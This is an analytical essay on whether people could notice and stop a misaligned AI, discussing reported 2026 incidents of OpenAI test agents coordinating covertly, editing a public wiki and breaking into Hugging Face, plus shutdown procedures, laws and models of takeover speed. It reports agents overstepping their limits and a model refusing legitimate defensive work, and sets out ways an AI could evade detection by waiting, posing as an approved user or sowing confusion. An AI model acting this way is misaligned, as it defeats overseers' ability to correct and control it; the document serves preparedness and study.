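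The study came out on 23 June 2026, the day after the edits on DseWiki stopped, and says its methods could not be tested on real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. By then, thousands of the agents' edits had appeared on that public website. The most obvious sign was the inhuman pace of editing. The study gives this kind of trace low value because an AI can easily imitate a human pace, but these agents did not. Even a simple search can therefore be worthwhile, at least until agents have a reason to be more careful.

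The study also finds that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. Monitoring software could improve while the people reading its alerts pay less attention.

### Caught, or misread?

The 2026 incidents are somewhat reassuring. The agents left tens of thousands of messages, crashed the service they depended on, and got in each other's way at Hugging Face. Three alerts at OpenAI and a detection system at Hugging Face picked up parts of what they were doing. The agents were eventually caught, and OpenAI withdrew the main model involved. A takeover would need far more agents to cooperate for longer, so they would have many more chances to make a mistake.

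In these incidents, people also saw the signs for weeks and misread them. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym agents only after they had broken into another company, and outsiders took the wiki edits for spam. Some of the most useful warnings came from clumsy mistakes that a more capable AI might avoid. The July outage, for example, led responders to discover the compromised server. Bollinger and colleagues mention a similar case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that keeps everything running doesn't give people this reason to investigate.

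The two readings are compatible, because the first is mostly about traces and alerts and the second is about understanding. The evidence for the first is strong for agents like these, but the evidence for the second depends more on OpenAI's own account, because METR and Redwood Research could examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, after most of the missed warnings. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who objected that such reviewers depend on the company's goodwill for access.

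These figures come from incidents that somebody discovered, so they don't show how many others remain hidden. They probably overstate how long the next similar case would last. In June OpenAI's staff looked at the message board and let it continue, but on 19 July they needed only hours to see that they should stop the test. After so much publicity, a security team that finds agents leaving each other notes will take it seriously. But the team may be no quicker to recognise a misaligned AI that does something unfamiliar, or one that does its approved work well and never needs a message board.

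## Whether people could stop it in time

Once someone understands that an AI is misbehaving, people still have to confirm the problem, find a person with the authority to act, accept the consequences of a shutdown, shut the AI down and check that the shutdown worked. The shutdown itself may be the quickest of these steps.

### From understanding to halting

Suppose an engineer at an AI company works out at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that agents have been running their own jobs on the company's chips.

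The engineer will want to confirm this first, because acting on a false alarm could interrupt weeks of work. Checking takes time, and the records may be unreliable if the agents could change them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that a response should still work when checking works badly, since some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. When a pause would cause little disruption, it makes sense to pause first and check afterwards.

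The engineer can probably stop one job, but may need an executive's permission to stop every copy of a model that customers are using. The executive then has to decide whether this is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and found that AI companies had no consistent approach to passing warnings up the hierarchy. OpenAI has since begun writing such rules for itself.

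Then somebody has to accept the damage from a shutdown, which grows quickly with its size. Owners are also reluctant to stop systems that earn money. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts measures against a hostile AI into three classes. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating the affected system. More severe measures include shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. The most severe is to shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Few leaders would order that without knowing whether people would still have food and medicine. The paper therefore recommends strengthening those supplies in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

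How quickly people can act depends on what they have prepared. If control fails by accident, for example because many agents compete for resources faster than people can follow, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers that act without waiting for anyone's permission, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. If an AI deliberately resists, the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise one by one, because the AI will adapt to each. The engineer may not know which kind of incident this is, so using a circuit breaker that is easy to reset seems a good first move.

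Finally, people have to check that the AI has stopped. According to the paper, an AI that people have only contained can start again when they restore its power and network connections. It might also have left inactive copies on other machines. In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every copy on its own machines.

### Who can act

People outside the AI company can also stop an AI, but they generally know less about it. The times in this table are rough guesses at how long people would take once they had decided to act, except for the AI company's times, which are based on what OpenAI did in July.

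| Who | What they can do | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop a job or cancel an agent's credentials | Minutes | May lack permission to stop anything larger |
| AI company | Stop all copies of a model on its machines | Hours for most copies, days for the last | Finding them all |
| Cloud company | Suspend an account or disconnect machines | Minutes to hours | Doesn't know what the customer is computing |
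| Grid operator | Cut off a site's electricity | Minutes, plus the time the site's own power lasts | Batteries and generators at the site |
| Government | Order or persuade the others to act | Days, or longer across borders | Legal powers, proof and foreign owners |

A grid operator could cut grid power to a whole data centre without understanding AI, but would have to be told which one. Backup generators might then keep it running for a day or more unless somebody at the site turned them off too. Cutting grid power wouldn't stop sites that generate all their own electricity.

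Governments have the widest reach but may be the least prepared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They learned of a huge fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

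In all four runs, the participants wanted to shut down the affected machines. They thought the government could do little of this alone and would need help from the many companies, some of them abroad, that make and run such machines. They were unsure which machines were most at risk. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because software switches might not work once an attacker was inside. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out.

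Each run lasted only two hours, and in the scenario the AI had spread everywhere before the participants knew about it. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about how officials would handle a smaller outbreak. But several participants had held the kind of senior post that would deal with a real outbreak, and they were judging the tools the government had at the time.

### What the law requires

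At the end of 2026, the law is better at making companies report an incident than at making them stop one.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", in practice up to 15 days |
| Deadline for the most urgent cases | 24 hours | 24 hours | Two days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
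| Power to halt | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules | The European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

California's deadlines come from the text of the state's law, SB 53, in the AI legislation archive AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law firm O'Melveny reports the fine that California's attorney general can seek in court. New York's deadlines are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), but the insurance information service IRMI notes that it takes effect only in January. The bill tracker BillTrack50 lists New York's fines.

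A $1 million fine is small for a company the size of Anthropic, which spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Both states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and most kinds count only after someone has been harmed. A company must report stolen model weights or a loss of control if either causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

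Only one kind of reportable incident requires no harm, and it is the closest to a quiet takeover. A company must report a model that deceives it in order to undermine its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company is the first to judge that risk. An AI that quietly used a thousand chips for itself without hurting anyone might not meet the definition.

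The reporting periods also start late. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the company decides that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If a company took 68 days to understand a reportable incident, as OpenAI did with its agents, its report would be due on day 71 in New York and day 83 in California. Even a 24-hour deadline allows more time than OpenAI's agents needed to spread through several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

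A report could still help people who have not noticed the same AI on their own systems, but they may never hear about it. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records laws, and officials may pass them to other parts of government but don't have to. California will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027 and New York from 2028. California's emergency office also accepts reports from the public through its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but this would help only if people recognised what they were seeing. The wiki moderator, for example, mistook the agents' posts for spam.

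Europe has the strongest power of the three. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But the article is about removing products from the European market. It's less clear how it would apply to a model that runs only inside a company, as OpenAI's test agents did, or to copies on machines outside Europe. Courts and governments elsewhere may have general emergency powers they could use against an AI, but officials would first have to work out which powers applied and persuade others that they did.

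### One data centre or many machines

An AI running in a single data centre is much easier to stop than one whose copies are scattered among thousands of machines with different owners in different countries. The data centre has a known address and an owner, and its staff can disconnect the network cables, turn off the power and check each machine on a list to confirm that nothing is running. If they make a mistake, the AI is still in the same building. To stop scattered copies, people have to find each one, persuade its owner or a court to act, and repeat the process for any they have missed.

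Researchers disagree about whether authorities could shut down scattered copies of an AI. Those who doubt it point out that powerful chips are already spread around the world, that nobody keeps track of them all, and that some suppliers barely check their customers. Human hackers and insurgent groups have survived determined efforts to eliminate them, partly because finding one small group doesn't always lead to the next. An AI with roughly human abilities might survive in the same way, especially if some countries didn't join the search.

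Those who are more optimistic reply that the AI has to earn money, pay for computing power and communicate to survive, and the more it does, the more traces it leaves. Stopping criminals from spending their proceeds on large amounts of computing power looks easier than stopping all online crime, which may be impossible. The size of frontier models also helps, because a copy of the model in the earlier cost example needs several of the best chips working together. If governments could agree to slow down AI development, they could probably also agree to keep closer track of chips.

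The two sides are closer than they first appear, because authorities could keep the AI away from most of the world's chips even if they never found the last copy. The surviving copies would then be a lasting nuisance, and perhaps a serious criminal problem, but they would have far less computing power than the people looking for them. They could become more dangerous if later discoveries let them do more with fewer chips.

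The outcome depends on whether people remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. Suppose an AI is running in 1,000 places and authorities close 20% of them each day. If it starts no new ones, the number falls below one after 31 days. If the surviving copies add 10% each day, the number changes daily by a factor of

0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88,

and the search takes about 54 days. If they add 25%, then

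0.8 × 1.25 = 1,

and the number never falls. Authorities would probably find the most careless copies first, so their success rate would drop over time. On the other hand, each discovery might teach them what to look for, as it did for the volunteers who found more traces of OpenAI's agents within hours of the first report.

The best time to stop a misaligned AI is before it leaves the computers of the company that runs it. If the company delays a shutdown for a week because of the cost, people could have to search for the AI across many countries instead of dealing with it in one building.

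### RAND's last resorts

If an AI spread around the world and threatened to destroy governments or kill large numbers of people, leaders might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three. Each could in theory have worldwide reach, and the United States could conceivably carry it out alone and at short notice.

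One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take

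15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

High-altitude nuclear explosions would probably destroy much of the electrical and communications equipment that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might recover faster than people would.

People could also try to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate, but it has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many satellite and private connections. Disabling the busiest of these would disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. The United States might find it easier to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run most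 of its central servers. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on the internet, so a long internet shutdown would do enormous harm. It also wouldn't remove the AI from machines already running it, and people would have to find those copies without using the internet.

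The last option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind of program would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the AI had less. Another would find copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A program good enough to defeat a capable AI might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. They would put limits on the program, but they could also give it whole data centres to run on, while the AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be large enough to make up for the limits.

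Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with each other in advance. This is good evidence against relying on a last-minute rescue, but much weaker evidence about the chance of stopping an AI earlier, because Vermeer chose an extreme case in which the AI is or soon will be everywhere and may be able to survive without human maintenance. When people know where the AI is running, Vermeer expects more limited measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to be better.

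Threats might not work on an AI either, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they point out that deterrence requires an opponent who understands the threat and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They want the government to prepare dedicated teams and put equipment in place before an emergency. They also want more secrecy, because developers currently train AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop it, which the three compare to giving an enemy one's war plans.

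### Confusion about who is to blame

So far the main obstacles have been technical and legal, but an AI could also make people less willing to act. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, Paul Christiano described a scenario in which a government takes dramatic steps to shut down an AI. Gibbs reports him saying that the AI could confuse people about what was happening. An ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the problem, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Any human allies the AI had recruited could add to the confusion.

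It seems plausible that an AI could delay a government's response by making people distrust the government, partly because they would have good reasons to be suspicious. A government that seized data centres and cut off communications would look much the same whether it was fighting an AI or its political opponents. The AI might gain enough time by persuading some judges, managers or soldiers to wait for more evidence, without having to persuade most people that the government was lying.

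Participants in RAND's exercise saw the attack as an act of war if China was behind it, and wanted to prepare for conflict. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so a mistake about who was to blame could have led them to fight the country whose help they most needed. They found some steps that would help in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. A government could prepare these before it knew who was responsible.

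The July break-in at Hugging Face weakly supports Christiano's argument. The two companies needed several days to work out whose agents were responsible, even though the agents weren't trying to start a quarrel. But an AI would find it harder to confuse people who already trusted each other and had agreed how to share evidence.

Christiano also worries about the decision to slow down AI development before any such emergency. He thinks AI could go from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months, while each company tells itself that a competitor will carry on if it stops. In one of the worst situations he describes, the United States decides that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. He said it may already be true that "our brakes are not good enough", and he wants developers to stop training larger models until they have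 better brakes.

### Reasons to expect a fast response

People often act much faster in an emergency than their normal procedures suggest. If an AI had visibly killed people or taken control of a power station, the public would demand action, and an executive who refused to shut it down would have to explain why. Disruption that seems unacceptable in a planning meeting can seem minor in an emergency. But public alarm can also make the response harder. Participants in RAND's exercise worried that panic would interfere with their plans and that some people might act on their own. A quiet takeover would also cause little alarm until late, because there would be nothing dramatic to see.

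Rival companies could help too. They have experts who understand similar models, and a misaligned AI that took over one company would threaten the others. A rival that finds suspicious traffic has less reason to explain it away than the company whose product is causing it, and might be eager to make it public. But competition could also make a company slower to admit that its own model was at fault, or to turn it off while its rivals kept theirs running.

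The strongest reason to think people could stop it in time may be that the defenders would have AI too. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and noted that most of the necessary expertise was in private companies. AI saved Hugging Face a lot of time in investigating its break-in. If the defenders have many more chips than the AI they're trying to stop, they can run many more AI assistants.

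This advantage depends on defenders having AI assistants that they can trust and that will do the work. If the misaligned AI is the best model available, defenders may have to choose between other copies of it and a weaker model. Even an honest model can be unhelpful in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when the first models it tried refused much of the work. A company can find out in advance which models will help, and keep one on its own machines in case the internet or a supplier isn't available.

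## Whether the AI or the response would be faster

How long people have to stop a misaligned AI depends on how fast it grows. If it needs a year to gather enough chips, people have time to meet, consult lawyers and get a second opinion, but they don't if it needs only ten days. A small model shows how the AI's growth, people's chances of noticing and the time they take to respond affect one another.

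### A race in chips

Let the AI start with R₀ chips that it shouldn't have, and pass the point of no return when it has R*. If its supply doubles every d days, it needs

T = d × log₂(R* ÷ R₀) days,

where log₂ gives the number of doublings.

People are more likely to notice a large theft than a small one, so the model assumes that each chip adds the same small amount, k, to the daily rate of noticing. On its way to R*, the AI uses (R* − R₀) × d ÷ ln 2 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip used for one day and ln 2 is about 0.69. Multiplying by k gives the number of times people would notice on average, and the chance that they never do is

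exp(−k × (R* − R₀) × d ÷ ln 2).

With k = 0.0001, people would notice an AI with 8 chips about once every three and a half years. If it grew to 10,000 chips, they would notice it about once a day.

Growing from 8 chips to 10,000 takes just over ten doublings. An AI that doubles every three days needs 31 days and uses about 43,000 chip-days. With that much use, people would notice 4.3 times on average, so the AI has about a 1% chance of reaching 10,000 chips unnoticed. An AI that doubles daily needs 10 days and 14,000 chip-days, and has about a 24% chance of going unnoticed.

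That assumes people can stop the AI the moment they notice it. If they need three days, noticing in the last three days is too late, and the chances rise to 12% and 84%. The table also includes a weekly doubling and a ten-day response. OpenAI took ten days in July 2026 to find the last copy of its misbehaving models, though it stopped most of them much sooner.

| AI doubles every | Time to reach 10,000 chips | AI's chance if people stop it at once | If they need 3 days | If they need 10 days |
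|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 72 days | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 days | 31 days | 1% | 12% | 65% |
| 1 day | 10 days | 24% | 84% | Almost 100% |

All the inputs are invented, so none of these percentages is a forecast, but the example shows that a slow response can matter more than poor detection. About half of the AI's chip-days fall in its last doubling, so a delay of one doubling time is about as bad as halving people's ability to notice the AI. If the AI doubles daily, a three-day delay is as bad as being eight times worse at noticing it. If the response took ten days, people would have to notice the AI within the first seven hours, when it has hardly any chips.

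The threshold is the most doubtful input. Ten thousand chips would be a small part of what a large developer uses, and probably wouldn't let an AI withstand a determined government. If the threshold were a million chips, an AI that doubled daily would almost never beat a three-day response, but it would still beat a ten-day response 87% of the time.

### Where growth stalls

An AI could double its chips every day only by taking over chips already installed, because building new ones would be far slower. If every doubling took about a year, which is Forethought's figure for the first industrial doubling, ten doublings would take about ten years. The model therefore applies only while the AI is spreading through existing machines.

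Growth can also fail at the start. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow a model from biology in which a population grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. The agents try to add more agents, and they lose some when people shut them down or their computing budget runs out. In each period the population changes by

N × (κp − μ),

where N is the number of agents, p is the chance that their attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the share lost. The population therefore grows only if p is greater than μ ÷ κ.

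If agents share what they learn, p rises with their number; if each works alone, it stays the same. With sharing, a large group may grow where a small one would die out, which biologists call a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to maintain their numbers. Each doubling of the group cuts its remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%, and the population starts to grow at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would not see that a larger group could grow.

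The threshold depends heavily on how fast people remove agents. Removing them one and a half times as fast, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise it from 463 agents to about 21,000. Shutting down stray agents quickly could therefore prevent a takeover even if nobody ever realised one was under way.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't know whether any existing group of agents is near such a threshold. They note that OpenAI's published results on related cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although the company ran about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Their model assumes that computers never run short and that a large group loses the same share of its agents as a small one. The chip model assumes nearly the opposite, that people become more likely to notice as the AI grows and that noticing once ends the whole attempt. A real response would probably fall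 between the two. People would find part of the group, and then more of it if they understood what they had found.

### A user nobody questions

The chip model also assumes that an AI becomes easier to detect as it gains more chips, which may not be true of an AI doing approved work. A research agent with 10,000 chips looks much the same as one with 5,000 if its owner keeps giving it more work.

An AI that doubled its chips only every 30 days would take about ten months to reach 10,000. If people were a hundred times less likely to notice each chip, the AI would have about a 65% chance of getting there unnoticed, even if people could stop it instantly once they noticed. It wouldn't need to be fast, and a quicker emergency response would hardly affect it. People would instead have to get better at checking what approved systems do.

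EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has published a model of this slower race. The model divides the work AI does to build new AI into two kinds. Cooperative work makes the next generation easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes it harder, and each kind tends to lead to more of the same. Cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative ones by accident, and monitoring finds and fixes some of these.

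With EleutherAI's central inputs, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. It would stay just under 10% if accidents were half as common, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. In the runs that go wrong, the uncooperative share typically passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI first contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest, this takes five months. These runs have no single handover that somebody could refuse.

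Observed misbehaviour usually rises along with real misbehaviour, which gives people some warning. But EleutherAI found that every run that ends well looks almost the same as one that ends badly. The model probably exaggerates one danger by assuming that AI systems pass all kinds of misbehaviour on to their successors, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. It could also understate the risk if a few kinds of misbehaviour spread much better than the rest. The central figure of 25% is therefore not very informative, but the similarity between good and bad runs is a reason to invest in better audits now.

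### Trying again

An AI that fails once may get another chance. If each attempt had a 1% chance and people learned nothing from the failures, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

But failures usually make people more watchful. If the first failure made people twice as likely to notice, the AI that doubled every three days would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of succeeding on its second attempt.

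People learn more when they understand what failed. OpenAI's first repair in July 2026, for example, made another break-in harder but did not address the agents' behaviour.

### Waiting

An AI may do better to wait before trying to take control. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might spend years or decades earning trust while people came to depend on it for energy, finance and communications. Because it doesn't age, it might lose little by waiting.

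Waiting is risky for the AI too, since developers replace their models often and further training might change its goals. Say an AI has a 5% chance of taking control now and would have a 10% chance in a year. If there is a 30% chance that its developer retires it first, waiting gives it

0.7 × 10% = 7%,

which is better than acting now. If the chance of retirement is 60%, waiting gives it only 4%. Replacing models quickly could therefore provoke early attempts, which would be alarming but much easier to defeat. This works less well if the AI expects its successor to share its goals, because then it loses little by being replaced.

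*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) looks at the incentive from the other direction. It considers an AI that values each step of the future at 99% of the step before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, and finds that the AI has a strong incentive to remove the threat. Simple arithmetic shows why so small a risk matters. If the AI gets one unit of value per step, its future is worth

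1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

without the risk of shutdown, but only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

with it. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, though, it would gain by trying only if it expected to succeed more than about half the time. Until then it would do better to wait, so a strong incentive to take control doesn't imply an early attempt.

If the AI waited, people would also have more time to improve their tests and build better ways to stop it. The AI and every other model with similar goals would have to behave well in every test. Some of them would probably misjudge their chances and act too soon. That might warn people about those still waiting, unless people concluded that catching the ones that acted early had solved the problem.

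### Fast thinking and fast effects

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people who expect AI to move quickly often combine: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He also distinguishes the direction of each claim from its speed. Someone could accept the first two claims and still expect the transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity.

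Fast thinking can matter for a takeover even if the world changes slowly. Without anyone building anything, better software lets an AI do more with the same chips, so it needs fewer of them. If an AI became ten times as efficient, it would need 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. If the number of chips it controlled doubled every three days, this lower requirement would raise its chance of getting enough unnoticed from 1% to 65%.

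Defenders can use better software too. If it made them ten times as likely to notice each chip, the AI's chance would fall back to about 1%, so the outcome would depend on which side got the improvement first.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how much warning people would get of an intelligence explosion. In their model, AI research is a series of improvements, each of which makes the next arrive sooner on average. They start from a doubling time of about four and a half months, and treat the results as illustrations, not forecasts.

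| Size of each improvement | Average time until the explosion | Middle 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months |

If each improvement raised the AI's ability by 1%, a monitor who saw every improvement and knew the normal rate would need to see about 130 of them to tell an explosion from steady growth with a 5% error rate. About 60% of the expected time would then remain. If each improvement doubled the AI's ability, the monitor would need to see about nine, and less than two months would remain on average. Real observers would do worse because they see papers and product releases rather than the improvements themselves.

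In Li and colleagues' model, the AI's ability never becomes infinite if each improvement speeds up research only after a fixed delay, such as the time a company needs to train and deploy a new AI system. But with a three-month delay, the number of digits needed to write down that ability would still eventually double about every six months. This result gives sceptics a reason to reject a literal singularity, but it doesn't show that people would have enough time to respond.

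### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In the debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mostly about fast thinking. That largely explains why Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AIs could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect these improvements to continue for long. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects many weaknesses of current AI, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

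The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither thought their probabilities were hugely different, and both thought the world needed a realistic plan either way. Kokotajlo claimed that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless the companies slow down substantially, but he rejected the suggestion that everyone would probably be dead within a couple of years.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he guessed around 2045 for an AI that could do everything a remote worker does, so his timeline has shortened too. He isn't especially pessimistic about the physical world, and expects that by the end of 2027 AIs will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

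*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes its figure for full-speed development from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and its slower pace from "Plan A", a proposal that Rodriguez and Cox describe. Under Plan A, countries would limit the growth of computing power and pause before building AI much more capable than the best human experts.

| Position | What changes | Pace |
|---|---|---|
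| AI Futures Project, at full speed | AI's abilities | Takeoff lasts 18 months |
| Kokotajlo's Plan A | Number of AIs | Doubles once or twice a year |
| Erdil | Share of work that AI can do | Median of 2040 for full automation |
| EleutherAI's failing runs | Uncooperative share of AI work | Passes 20% after 5–17 months |
| Yampolskiy | Human dependence on AI | Years or decades |

These paces are all far slower than doubling every day. People would have only days to respond if an AI escaped and spread through existing machines, as in Paul Christiano's scenario. Before that, AI would advance more slowly, but so would the response, because it would consist of laws and company policies. New York's reporting law, for example, takes effect nine months after the governor signed it. AI's abilities would double twice in that time if they doubled every four and a half months.

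The AI Futures Project expects a very fast takeoff but still thinks an organised response could make a large difference. In its worked example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats these numbers as judgments rather than measurements.

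### What each side can answer

The sceptics' best reply to the fast side is that a takeover needs several uncertain things to happen in a row. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI improving itself won't soon lead to an intelligence explosion. Even if it did, the AI would still have to turn its ideas into control of other people's machines, and each step could expose it. Erdil also makes a good point that a few rounds of AI speeding up AI research don't show that the loop will continue through many more, especially if computing power doesn't grow with it.

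People who think the AI would be faster can reply that today's AI is a poor guide to what automated research would produce. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models can't simply replace office workers, and thinks their limited ability to learn holds them back, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. In his interview with Patel, Christiano argued that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, slow laboratories and factories wouldn't necessarily slow the decisive part of a takeover, because the AI could use machines and people already there.

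This reply is strong against anyone who relies on physical delay alone, but weaker against someone who expects people to use the time before automation to improve their monitoring and practise shutting systems down. Sceptics about speed still need an answer to the example of the approved AI that takes ten months and never does anything suspicious. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether an explosion is near, and the ten-month example gives that view some support.

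Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. On his timetable, waiting for better evidence may do little harm, and a pause might be more useful once people better understand what they are trying to prevent. But on Kokotajlo's timetable, the evidence might arrive only a few months before it is too late to act. People who are unsure who is right could start with preparations that make sense on both timetables, such as deciding who may order a shutdown and testing how long one takes.
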